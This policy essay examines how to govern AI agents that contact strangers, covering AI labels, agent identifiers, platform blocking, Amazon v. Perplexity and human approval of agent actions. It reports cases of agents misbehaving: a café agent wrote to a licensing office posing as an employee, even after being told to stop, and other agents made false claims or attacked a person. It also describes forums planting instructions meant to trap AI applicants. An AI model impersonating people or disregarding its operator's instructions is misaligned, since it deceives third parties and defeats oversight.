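Disclosing more than the fact that an agent is an AI doesn't always help either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A warning about the flattery made them trust the chatbot slightly less but had little effect on how far they accepted its advice.

AI labels reduce trust in whoever uses them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust, even among people who already suspected it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that trust fell in these experiments whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An operator who discloses that an agent is an AI therefore loses some trust, even when the law requires the disclosure.

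### Is a label worth requiring?

The best argument for a label is that people may reasonably want to give a person's letter more time than a machine's, and they can't make that choice without knowing which they have received. This argument holds whether or not a label makes messages less persuasive. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, raised a related worry about the forum ChangeMyView, asking whether it can still serve its purpose if members don't trust that they are arguing with people. A label would also have helped Sinan Can Demir, who believed AISI's agents were human while arguing with them.

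Labels that disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI did little to change people's views, so protection from manipulation is a weaker argument for requiring them. A notice that also disclosed the operator and the purpose would probably protect people better. Operators have a reason to resist such a notice, because participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

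Any version of a disclosure rule is hard to enforce. National authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Google has to take such fines seriously, but an anonymous operator doesn't. An authority also has to notice that an agent wrote a message before it can act, and this can be difficult. Users of ChangeMyView, an online debate forum, didn't suspect the AI-written comments posted there over four months.

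If only honest operators use labels, a missing label can mislead. Suppose agents write a share *m* of the emails people get from strangers, and a share *c* of those emails carry a label. The chance that an unlabelled email comes from an agent is then

*m*(1 − *c*) / (*m*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *m*)

If agents write half of all emails and label 90% of theirs, the chance that an agent wrote an unlabelled email is 9%. If they label only half, the chance is 33%, so a reader who assumes that a person wrote every unlabelled email would be wrong about a third of them. Research on warnings about disputed content suggests that people do make this kind of mistake. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

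Rob Pike received a thank-you note that disclosed that an AI had written it. He was still furious, because he objected to getting such a message at all. Without the disclosure he might have enjoyed the note, but only because he would have been wrong about who was thanking him. The disclosure prevented that mistake, but it did not save him the time of reading the message or make it welcome.

A duty to label agents as AI still seems worth imposing, mainly on suppliers of finished products. It costs them almost nothing, and many users never change a default, so they would leave the label on. The duty would do little to stop operators who want to deceive people, and it gives honest operators no reason to send fewer emails. It may even put honest operators at a disadvantage if platforms that block agents make no exception for labelled ones.

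## Can a third party trace an agent, and may platforms shut it out?

Someone who gets an unwanted message from an agent usually can't find out who runs the agent. Researchers have designed identifiers that would make tracing possible, but an operator who builds their own agent could leave them out. Platforms are mostly free to refuse agents by closing accounts or blocking connections. It is less clear when a platform can get a court to keep out an agent acting for one of its own customers. In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that Amazon probably couldn't use an anti-hacking law to do this.

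An AI label doesn't help with tracing, because it doesn't identify the operator. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces emails from two self-described AI agents. One called itself "an autonomous Claude instance" and signed as Tenner, while the other gave a website as its name. Neither email named a person or company behind the agent, and Tenner's rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity. A complaint sent in reply would have reached the agent, but perhaps not anyone who could switch it off.

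In the United States, a person with a serious complaint can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform to hand over the account's records. Since *Dendrite v. Doe*, a New Jersey decision from 2001, many courts have first required some evidence that the claim is sound. A lawsuit might be worth the cost to Scott Shambaugh, since the operator of the agent that attacked him came forward only anonymously. Hardly anyone would sue over a sales pitch, and the records may contain only a disposable email address.

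### What an identifier would contain

*Visibility into AI Agents* was an early proposal for identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the system for users). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could be done. Each ID has two parts. The identifier is a unique string for one "instance" of a system (roughly, one user's continuous session with it). The attributes are any other information that might help people decide how to deal with that instance, such as its deployer, its safety documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

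To work as an identifier, a label has to differ for every agent. If *x* and *y* are two different agents, then

id(*x*) ≠ id(*y*)

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that some obvious candidates fail this test. Everyone who runs the same release of a model has the same version number and the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files. The email to Rob Pike gave its sender's name as "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", so Pike could tell which model had written it but not which of the model's many users was responsible.

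An identifier may also be unique only within one service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls this a local identifier, and calls one that works anywhere on the internet a global identifier. GitHub, for example, couldn't identify an agent from its customer number at OpenAI. With a global identifier, GitHub could ask the company that issued it to confirm that the agent exists.

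### From a message back to its operator

In the scheme that Chan and colleagues describe, the deployer issues the ID. For an agent that sends email, it could work like this:

1. The deployer creates an identifier when a user starts a session, and records which customer account it belongs to.
2. When the agent asks an email provider to send a message, its software passes the ID along with the request.
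3. The provider checks the ID and stores it with the message.
4. A recipient who objects reports the message to the provider, which forwards the ID to the deployer.
5. The deployer finds the account. It can warn the operator, stop the agent or, if a court orders it, reveal the operator's name.

The recipient doesn't need to learn who the operator is to get the emails stopped. Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity to the ID only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's agent controls critical infrastructure.

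Chan and colleagues illustrate tracing with a scam. A user tells an agent to create several sub-agents, perhaps on different companies' systems, and have them phone victims. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. The IDs link back to the original agent, which leads the police to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also trace the agents' internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

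An ID is useful only if it is hard to forge. The scheme has to protect against three kinds of fraud.

| What an attacker could do | Protection |
|---|---|
| Change the ID on its way to the recipient | An encrypted connection |
| Invent an ID and claim that a known company issued it | The company's digital signature on the ID |
| Copy a genuine ID onto another agent's message | A signature that ties the ID to that particular message |

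Even a genuine ID can contain wrong information, because the issuer may be careless or dishonest. Chan and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the model's safety documentation.

Some agents already sign their requests to websites. A browser normally identifies itself with a "user-agent string", a line of text that any program can change. Under HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, a company publishes one half of a pair of cryptographic keys and its agent signs each request with the other half, so the website can check that the request came from that company's agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. The signature identifies OpenAI but not the user, and it doesn't cover emails the agent sends. Email providers have their own signatures. Gmail's, for instance, proves that a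 message came from Gmail, but Gmail signs a person's messages and an agent's in the same way.

NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, covering how existing standards for logins and permissions could apply to agents. The paper is mainly about agents inside organisations, which can find out which employee set an agent up, whereas a garden secretary who gets an email from an unknown agent can't find out who is behind it.

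Step 2 is the weakest part of the scheme for an agent like OpenClaw. The company that runs the model can send an ID to the framework, but the framework sends email through the operator's own mailbox, and nothing forces it to pass the ID on. The email provider could refuse to send an agent's messages without an ID, but it would first have to know which of its users were agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a service that deals only with agents can easily demand IDs, while one that also deals with people or ordinary software will find this harder. Most of the services through which agents reach strangers also deal with people or ordinary software.

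### Which agent did it?

An ID scheme also has to define what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up their home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and works with a group of small, free Qwen models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

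The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Copies may share a goal or work against each other, and agents built on different companies' models may act as a single team. Large teams already exist. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

The agent that attacked Shambaugh raised a similar problem, though no copies were involved. It ran on several companies' models in turn. Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, each company would have issued its own IDs, and none of them would have covered the agent's whole history. An ID for such an agent would have to be tied to the framework or the account.

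Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need. The first, "thin" identity, links each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. With that link, a victim knows whom to sue and a regulator can enforce a licence. It also has to work against people who would prefer to stay hidden, and copying a model is far easier than creating a false company or stealing someone's identity.

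"Thick" identity means identifying an AI agent as a lasting unit with stable goals, so that the law can reward or punish the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary because tracing an agent to a human often won't be enough. The human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful, solvent operator may have had no practical way to foresee or prevent what the agent did. They argue that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable.

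One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, but its actions would be legally valid only with a digital certificate. The certificate would be traceable to the human owners, which provides thin identity. Thick identity would develop over time, because an A-corp would need money and computing power to pursue its goals, so the AI systems in charge would share control only with others that had the same goals. They would also avoid harm for which the company might have to pay damages.

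That second argument is speculative, since it depends on how AI systems would behave inside companies that don't exist yet. The simpler benefit for a third party is that an A-corp would be a defendant with assets. But an owner could put only $50 into the company and let it email any number of people, so the law would have to require minimum capital or insurance. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and states that have ruled out legal personhood for AI would have to reverse that decision.

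In most incidents with strangers so far, thin identity would have been enough. Pike knew from the email that AI Village was responsible. Shambaugh needed a name, and the Philadelphia police needed to know that Anthropic had sent them a false tip.

### Objections to identifiers

A rule that every agent must be traceable would also apply to people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee whose agent sends journalists evidence of fraud. A sealed identifier would protect them better than a published name, and would be less likely to conflict with the First Amendment. Anyone could record the identifier, but only its issuer could match it to a person, as with a car's number plate. This protection depends on the issuer keeping its records private. Chan and colleagues warn that hackers could steal the records that match IDs to accounts, and that governments could force companies to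 reveal who runs a particular system.

IDs could make it easier to watch people who have done nothing wrong. Websites could use a long-lived ID to follow an agent around the internet, as they use cookies to follow browsers. A record of an agent's job searches, doctors' appointments and gift purchases would reveal a great deal about its user. Giving the agent a different ID for each website would prevent this tracking, but websites could then no longer warn each other about an agent that sends spam. Chan and colleagues count such warnings among the main benefits of IDs, because an agent blocked by one service can currently move on to another.

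A stolen ID could also lead to the wrong person. An operator blamed for somebody else's spam may lack the expertise to show how the scheme failed, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

The most serious practical objection is that a determined operator can ignore the scheme. Chan and colleagues did not work out how IDs would function for people who run agents themselves. They suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates that browsers check. But Let's Encrypt checks that someone controls a website, not who that person is. A similar service for agents could let a forum ban an agent and recognise it if it returned with the same ID, but a victim still wouldn't know whom to sue, and the operator could request a new ID.

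Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents handle money or contact people. A service could limit how much agents without IDs can do, but they think it should still admit those agents. That seems right for now, because a strict ID requirement would mostly affect hobbyists who couldn't get an ID, while a scammer's agent could pose as a human.

### How websites treat agents that declare themselves

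Operators have little reason to identify their agents if doing so brings no benefit. Tenner, the first of the two agents that wrote to Schneier, complained about this. By its own account, it had a server, $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. One of its rules was never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. In twenty hours, it wrote, identity checks never stopped it, because other barriers always stopped it first, including captchas, distrust of its network address and a forum's minimum account age.

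Tenner also wrote that it declared itself an AI in the first line of every post, and that websites refused it just as they would an agent that didn't. "There is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled," it concluded. This is one agent's account of one day, and Tenner may have misjudged why some websites refused it. But the main point is plausible, because a captcha comes before the first post, so a declaration in the post can't affect the captcha's result.

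The second agent reported a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums. It said that 477 forums had responded to its queries and that 257 of them required new members to fill in an application. It found an instruction meant for AI in eight of the 257 forms, about 3%. A person would ignore the instruction, but a language model might follow it and reveal that an AI had filled in the form. These eight forums were protecting themselves by using the same weakness that lets a malicious web page steer an agent.

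By the agent's count, 67,110 of the network's 530,509 users, or nearly 13%, belonged to a forum with such a trap. A single large forum accounts for 87% of those users, so the practice was still rare. The agent said that only three of the traps asked for something software could check automatically, and that they would catch only naive models. It also said it hadn't applied to any of the forums.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned an agent called Tom that had written and edited articles on subjects such as Constitutional AI, a method of training models. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that Tom then published several blog posts complaining about the ban. Tom wrote that its edits had cited verifiable sources and that editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was real enough to have chosen its own subjects. Even if the sources were good, somebody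 had to check them, and an agent can produce articles much faster than volunteers can review them. The editors therefore had a reason to refuse Tom whatever the quality of any one article.

Tenner's conclusion was too broad, because some platforms have a channel for declared bots. Wikipedia's bot policy lets approved bots edit from marked accounts and makes their operators responsible for the edits. GitHub's terms allow a "machine account" if a human sets it up, provides a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does. Both rules require a person to answer for the software, which an AI label doesn't provide. GitHub's rule evidently didn't help Shambaugh find that person, since a valid email address can still be anonymous.

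### Amazon v. Perplexity

Unlike the agents on Wikipedia and GitHub, which had their own accounts, the agent in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity uses a customer's account. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store, but later let them log in to customers' accounts and disguised Comet as Google Chrome to hide this. Amazon wanted Comet to identify the agent in its user-agent string, which would have let Amazon block it.

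Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that trespass is still trespass when it "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. It argued that an agent has the same permissions as the person directing it, according to National Technology News' *Amazon Sends Cease And Desist To Perplexity*.

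To win under the federal law, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. Users had let a company into their Facebook accounts, and it sent messages to their friends. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the rule lets a platform revoke another company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords.

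In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, applied the hacking laws to Perplexity and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues, although she had called the decision a close one. The Ninth Circuit paused the order within days and overturned it on 4 August. Before that reversal, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort".

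The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The law punishes "whoever" does so without permission, and Judge Milan Smith wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool. The court then considered whether Perplexity had used that tool to enter Amazon's systems. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

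Judge Smith also reasoned that the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts read unclear parts of it in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, a customer who asked Comet to buy something might be guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for instance, that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method.

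The ruling is narrow. The court wrote that it was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including tort claims. It might also decide differently about agents that use a browser on their maker's servers, because the maker's computers then connect directly to the website. That situation looks more like *Power Ventures*, and a platform would have a better case. OpenClaw running on an operator's own laptop is closer to Comet.

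Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Proving this may matter a good deal, because the ruling depended on how those servers work. The trial court does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint by early December 2026.

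The appeals court expressly left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service, and Amazon has also done so without going to court. In September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it wrote that the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods.

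### Should platforms be able to refuse?

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app is a separate business that takes orders for a restaurant, while a Comet user buys directly from Amazon with their own account. Comet is more like an assistant whom the customer sends with a shopping list. Unlike a human assistant, though, Comet sends pictures of Amazon's pages to another company, and a mistake or security flaw in its software could affect thousands of customers at once. Amazon therefore has a legitimate interest in knowing when a shopper is using an agent.

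Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse other companies' agents. It launched its own in 2025, and Perplexity accuses it of protecting its advertising revenue. If the largest store can block every agent but its own, customers can't choose software that compares its prices with those of other stores. People who find websites hard to use, for instance because of poor sight, would lose help they need.

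The user's claim is strongest when the agent does something that the platform already lets that user do and nobody else has to deal with the agent. Buying batteries through the user's own account meets both conditions. Posting in a forum doesn't meet the second, because other members read the posts and volunteers moderate them. Tom and Tenner had an even weaker claim, since they were seeking accounts for themselves, not carrying out a customer's errand. A forum or encyclopedia should be free to refuse such agents without showing that their contributions are bad.

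Whether identifiers work also depends on how freely platforms may refuse agents. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself so that Amazon could block it. If websites block every agent that identifies itself, honest operators will be shut out and the others will have a reason to hide. Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents skip captchas in exchange for showing an ID, which would give operators a reason to use one. For dominant stores, the law could go further by requiring agents to identify themselves and forbidding the store to refuse an identified agent merely because it is an agent. The store could still block an agent that overloaded its servers or mishandled passwords. Legislators would have to decide which platforms count as dominant, but the EU has already done this for other purposes under its Digital Markets Act, which covers Amazon's marketplace.

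## Which actions should need a human's approval?

An operator should approve an agent's first message to a stranger, its filings with public authorities, its promises of money, and anything it publishes about a named person. These actions are hard to undo, and much of the harm they can do falls on people who never agreed to deal with the agent. Requiring approval at every step probably isn't safer, because people who get many requests stop reading them. For most other actions, limits built into the software or a review afterwards work at least as well.

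### Between full autonomy and drafting only

Operators have several options between a fully autonomous agent, which sends whatever it writes, and one that only writes drafts for a person to send. They can combine these options.

| Rule | How it works for an agent with a mailbox | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every outbound action | The operator confirms each email before it goes out | The operator may stop reading them |
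| Approve some types of action | The operator confirms emails to new contacts, but not replies | The software has to sort the emails correctly |
| Spending and sending limits | The software stops the agent after ten emails or $50 in a day | A single email can do harm |
| List of allowed recipients | The agent can write only to a company's existing suppliers | People on the list can still get false or pointless messages |
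| Review afterwards | The operator reads a log every evening | The recipient already has the message |
| Power to stop the agent | The operator can switch it off at any time | Somebody has to notice the problem first |

In 2023, when agents could do very little, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al.) described most of these options. It proposed that users approve any action too important to get wrong even occasionally, such as a large, irreversible payment. Agents would also "time out" at intervals until a person let them continue. For everything else, users would get a ledger of what the agent had done, which covers more actions than approval does and doesn't slow the agent down. Actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. By that standard, an email to a stranger needs approval, because nobody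 can unsend it.

Shavit and colleagues also expected problems with approval. A person needs enough context to understand what they are approving, and someone with many decisions to make has little time for each. They asked whether a minimum review time might keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", but did not answer. They also noted that an agent can get around a ban by emailing someone and persuading them to do the forbidden thing. Treating email as harmless therefore weakens all the other rules.

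Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when its user switches it off. Two people now expect a meeting that may never happen, so the agent should prepare a message in advance that tells them it has stopped. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that the company running the agent or the data centre should be able to switch the agent off if the user can't or won't. They leave open how a third party would tell a user that their agent is causing harm.

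### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as something developers choose, regardless of the agent's capabilities. It defines five levels by the user's role. The table applies them to an agent preparing to email a garden secretary.

| Level | User's role | What the user does about the email |
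|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and writes the email, with suggestions from the agent |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work, and can edit the draft or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and the draft, which the agent then changes |
| 4 | Approver | Confirms the email, if sending is on the list of actions that need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

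The levels describe how far an agent involves its user, but a third party can't tell from them whether a person approved a particular action. In this framework the user can be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent might get approval from software. A level 3 agent could consult a person about its general plan and then email 300 strangers without showing anyone the text.

The essay also proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. An outside body, such as AISI or METR, would issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher, and that body would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them.

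To find an agent's level, evaluators would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If its success rate fell below a chosen threshold, they would add more human help each round until it reached the threshold. This test partly measures capability, which the essay treats as separate from autonomy. For example, ChaosGPT ran at level 5 because it never asked anyone for approval, but the test would not have rated it level 5 because it would have failed the unaided round.

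Certificates would suit a finished product whose maker controls updates, but they would work poorly for OpenClaw because its operator can change the model, tools and instructions in an afternoon.

### The AI-run café in Stockholm

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents by giving them real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. Human baristas make the coffee, and an agent called Mona manages the business. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the company told the agent to try to make a profit, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed. Fortune (2026) reports that the company aims to have no human "decision-makers".

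The agent did much of the job. It hired two baristas, arranged electricity and internet, and got permits for food handling and outdoor seating. It also sold one customer 300 prepaid coffees for $952, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The table sorts some of its mistakes, as reported by PYMNTS, Brooks, and Andon Labs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

| What the agent did | Could anyone undo it? | Who bore the cost? | Had they agreed to deal with the café? | What might have prevented it |
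|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove | Perhaps, by returning them | Andon Labs | Yes | Approval of products the café had never bought |
| Placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours | No, $106 went on delivery fees | Mostly Andon Labs | Yes | A limit of one order per supplier per day |
| Sent suppliers several "EMERGENCY" emails to change or cancel orders | No | The suppliers' staff | Yes, but not to repeated corrections | A check on the original order |
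| Sent the police its own sketch of a street it had never seen | The application, but not the time spent on it | The police | No | Approval by someone who knew the street |
| Wrote to the alcohol licensing office as if it were an employee | Only by writing again | The officials and the employee | No | A signature that the software adds and the agent can't change |
| Messaged baristas outside working hours | No | The baristas | Yes, but not at those hours | Software that holds messages until the next shift |

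The "EMERGENCY" emails show why it matters which action a human checks. By the time the agent wrote one, a supplier already had a wrong order, and holding the email for approval might have made things worse. The operator needed to check the order, though even that may not have been the best remedy. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that the agent probably forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Software that added a list of open orders to every prompt might have prevented many of the mistakes without taking up anyone's time.

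Human approval would have stopped the sketch only if the right person had reviewed it. A barista could have checked it by looking out of the window, but an engineer in San Francisco might well have approved it. The police sent it back for revision, so a public office did the checking that the operator had not done.

A list of allowed recipients would have caught none of these mistakes, because the café needed to write to its suppliers, the police and the licensing office, and a list can't block a bad message to someone on it. Lists do work well against messages to the wrong people, and one would have stopped AI Village's email to Rob Pike.

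Suppliers can also protect themselves to some extent by charging for changed orders or dropping a difficult customer, but the police can't refuse to deal with applicants. That is a good reason to require a human's approval for official filings, even if an agent can order napkins without it.

Operators often skip human approval to save money, but the café had little to lose. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café's takings were so low that the cost of running the model matched or exceeded them on many days. Having a person spend a few minutes approving each official letter would hardly have changed the café's financial result.

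### Do people read what they approve?

The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask by default before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are safe to approve.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one approval request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate automated classifier that judges each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone.

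Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since an agent is more useful to people when it interrupts them less. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But these users chose their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

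Many users also avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. An earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, found that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but in a different way. Interrupting works for code on the user's own machine but is less useful for email, because an interruption after the agent clicks "Send" comes too late.

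Asking less often should help people notice more. If a person catches each harmful action with probability *c*, the chance of catching at least one of *k* is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of which are emails to strangers, and two of those emails would do harm. If the operator must approve all 200 actions, most requests come after the fiftieth, so *c* is about 5% and the chance of stopping at least one harmful email is about 10%. If the agent asks only about the ten emails, *c* is about 17% and the chance is 31%. People may do better with emails, which are easier to read than the coding commands these rates come from, but 31% is still a poor result for a safeguard.

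People examine some requests more closely than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. An operator might therefore pay more attention to one page listing the recipients and the proposed text than to 40 separate emails. The approval would have to cover the exact wording as well as the list, because AI Village's agents mostly started making false claims only after several emails, and someone who had approved just the plan would have missed them.

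Agents that need approval only for irreversible actions may not have to ask often. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Nearly half of the activity in that study was software engineering, so the share would be far higher for an agent whose whole job is outreach.

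Some people already require approval for only some of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who lets Claude Code write all his code without approval. When it reviews other people's code for him, he turns approval back on and reads each comment before it goes out.

### What current products ask before sending

At launch, AutoGPT asked for approval by default, ChatGPT agent needed supervision while it sent email, and Google's Chrome agent paused before purchases and social media posts. The trend is now towards automated checks. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that, by default, most Claude apps would stop asking users to approve each action. A classifier would allow safe actions and block risky ones, and Claude would look for another approach after a block. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in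 a session.

This change could help or hurt third parties. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, which describes many harmful emails, and it isn't affected by fatigue. But it assesses actions by whether they fit what the user wanted, and the thank-you note to Pike fitted "Do random acts of kindness". Anthropic tested the classifier on dangerous commands and attempts to hijack the agent, so the 89% figure doesn't show how often it would stop an email that is unwelcome or untrue.

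### Do agents follow written rules?

Operators can also tell an agent what not to do, with mixed results. Andon Labs told the café's agent to stop posing as an employee in emails to the licensing office, but the agent did it again under a different employee's name, according to PYMNTS. It may have lost the instruction from its context window, or read it as covering only the first employee. At the company's San Francisco shop, another agent wrote a lateness policy but had to be reminded of it before dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

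AI Village got better results when it told its agents not to send unsolicited email. That instruction also covered any new account an agent might open. A confirmation step in one email account doesn't protect anyone if the agent can open a second account or post through a web form.

The software should enforce every rule it can. Fixed signatures and daily limits then apply even if the model fails to account for them, provided that the agent can't change or bypass the software. The model still needs instructions for rules that software can't easily check, such as "Don't claim that a charity has endorsed us unless it has."

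A new model may also follow the same instructions differently. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that when Andon Labs switched the café's agent from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT 5.5, a barista found that it began checking stock down to the box and asking why a table hadn't ordered buns. An operator who trusts an agent to deal with suppliers therefore has reason to require approval again for a while after changing the model.

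### Should contacting a stranger remain a human decision?

Willison thinks operators should stay involved in every outbound action that affects others, and the café strengthened that view. Willison considers it unethical to run experiments that take up the time of people who haven't agreed to take part. By this standard the café was worse than AI Village, because suppliers had to correct the agent's orders and the police had to assess its drawing, while someone who receives an unwanted thank-you note doesn't have to do anything.

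Approving every step may well remove the benefit of using an agent that runs hundreds of commands, but this is a weaker objection to approving emails. If writing a good enquiry takes ten minutes and reading the agent's draft takes one, an operator who reads every draft still saves nine minutes on each.

Requiring approval also limits how many emails agents send, even when it catches no mistakes. An operator who reads each email spends about as much time on it as the recipient will, so sending thousands takes a lot of the operator's time. If iLands' users had to read every draft, their agents would presumably send far fewer emails. This benefit disappears if people click "approve" without reading, so a cap on daily messages is a useful addition.

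The other reply is that approval turns a person into a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers, a human with little real control takes the blame and protects the technology and its makers. Shavit and colleagues cite Elish when they warn that someone may be held responsible for harm they could not reasonably have prevented. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so blaming the individual who clicked would do little to prevent the next such approval.

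Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* makes a related argument, using an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% approval to question whether the human is a safeguard at all. The high approval rate is a good reason not to count a click as proof of review, but it doesn't show that people should have no say. Someone who sets up an agent, gives it a mailbox and reads ten drafts a day has real control, and can fairly be blamed for a bad email among them.

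An employee who has to review 300 emails an hour from someone else's agent has 12 seconds for each. The employer chose that pace, so the employer should be responsible for the emails that are approved.

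## What rules have been made or proposed for agents as such?

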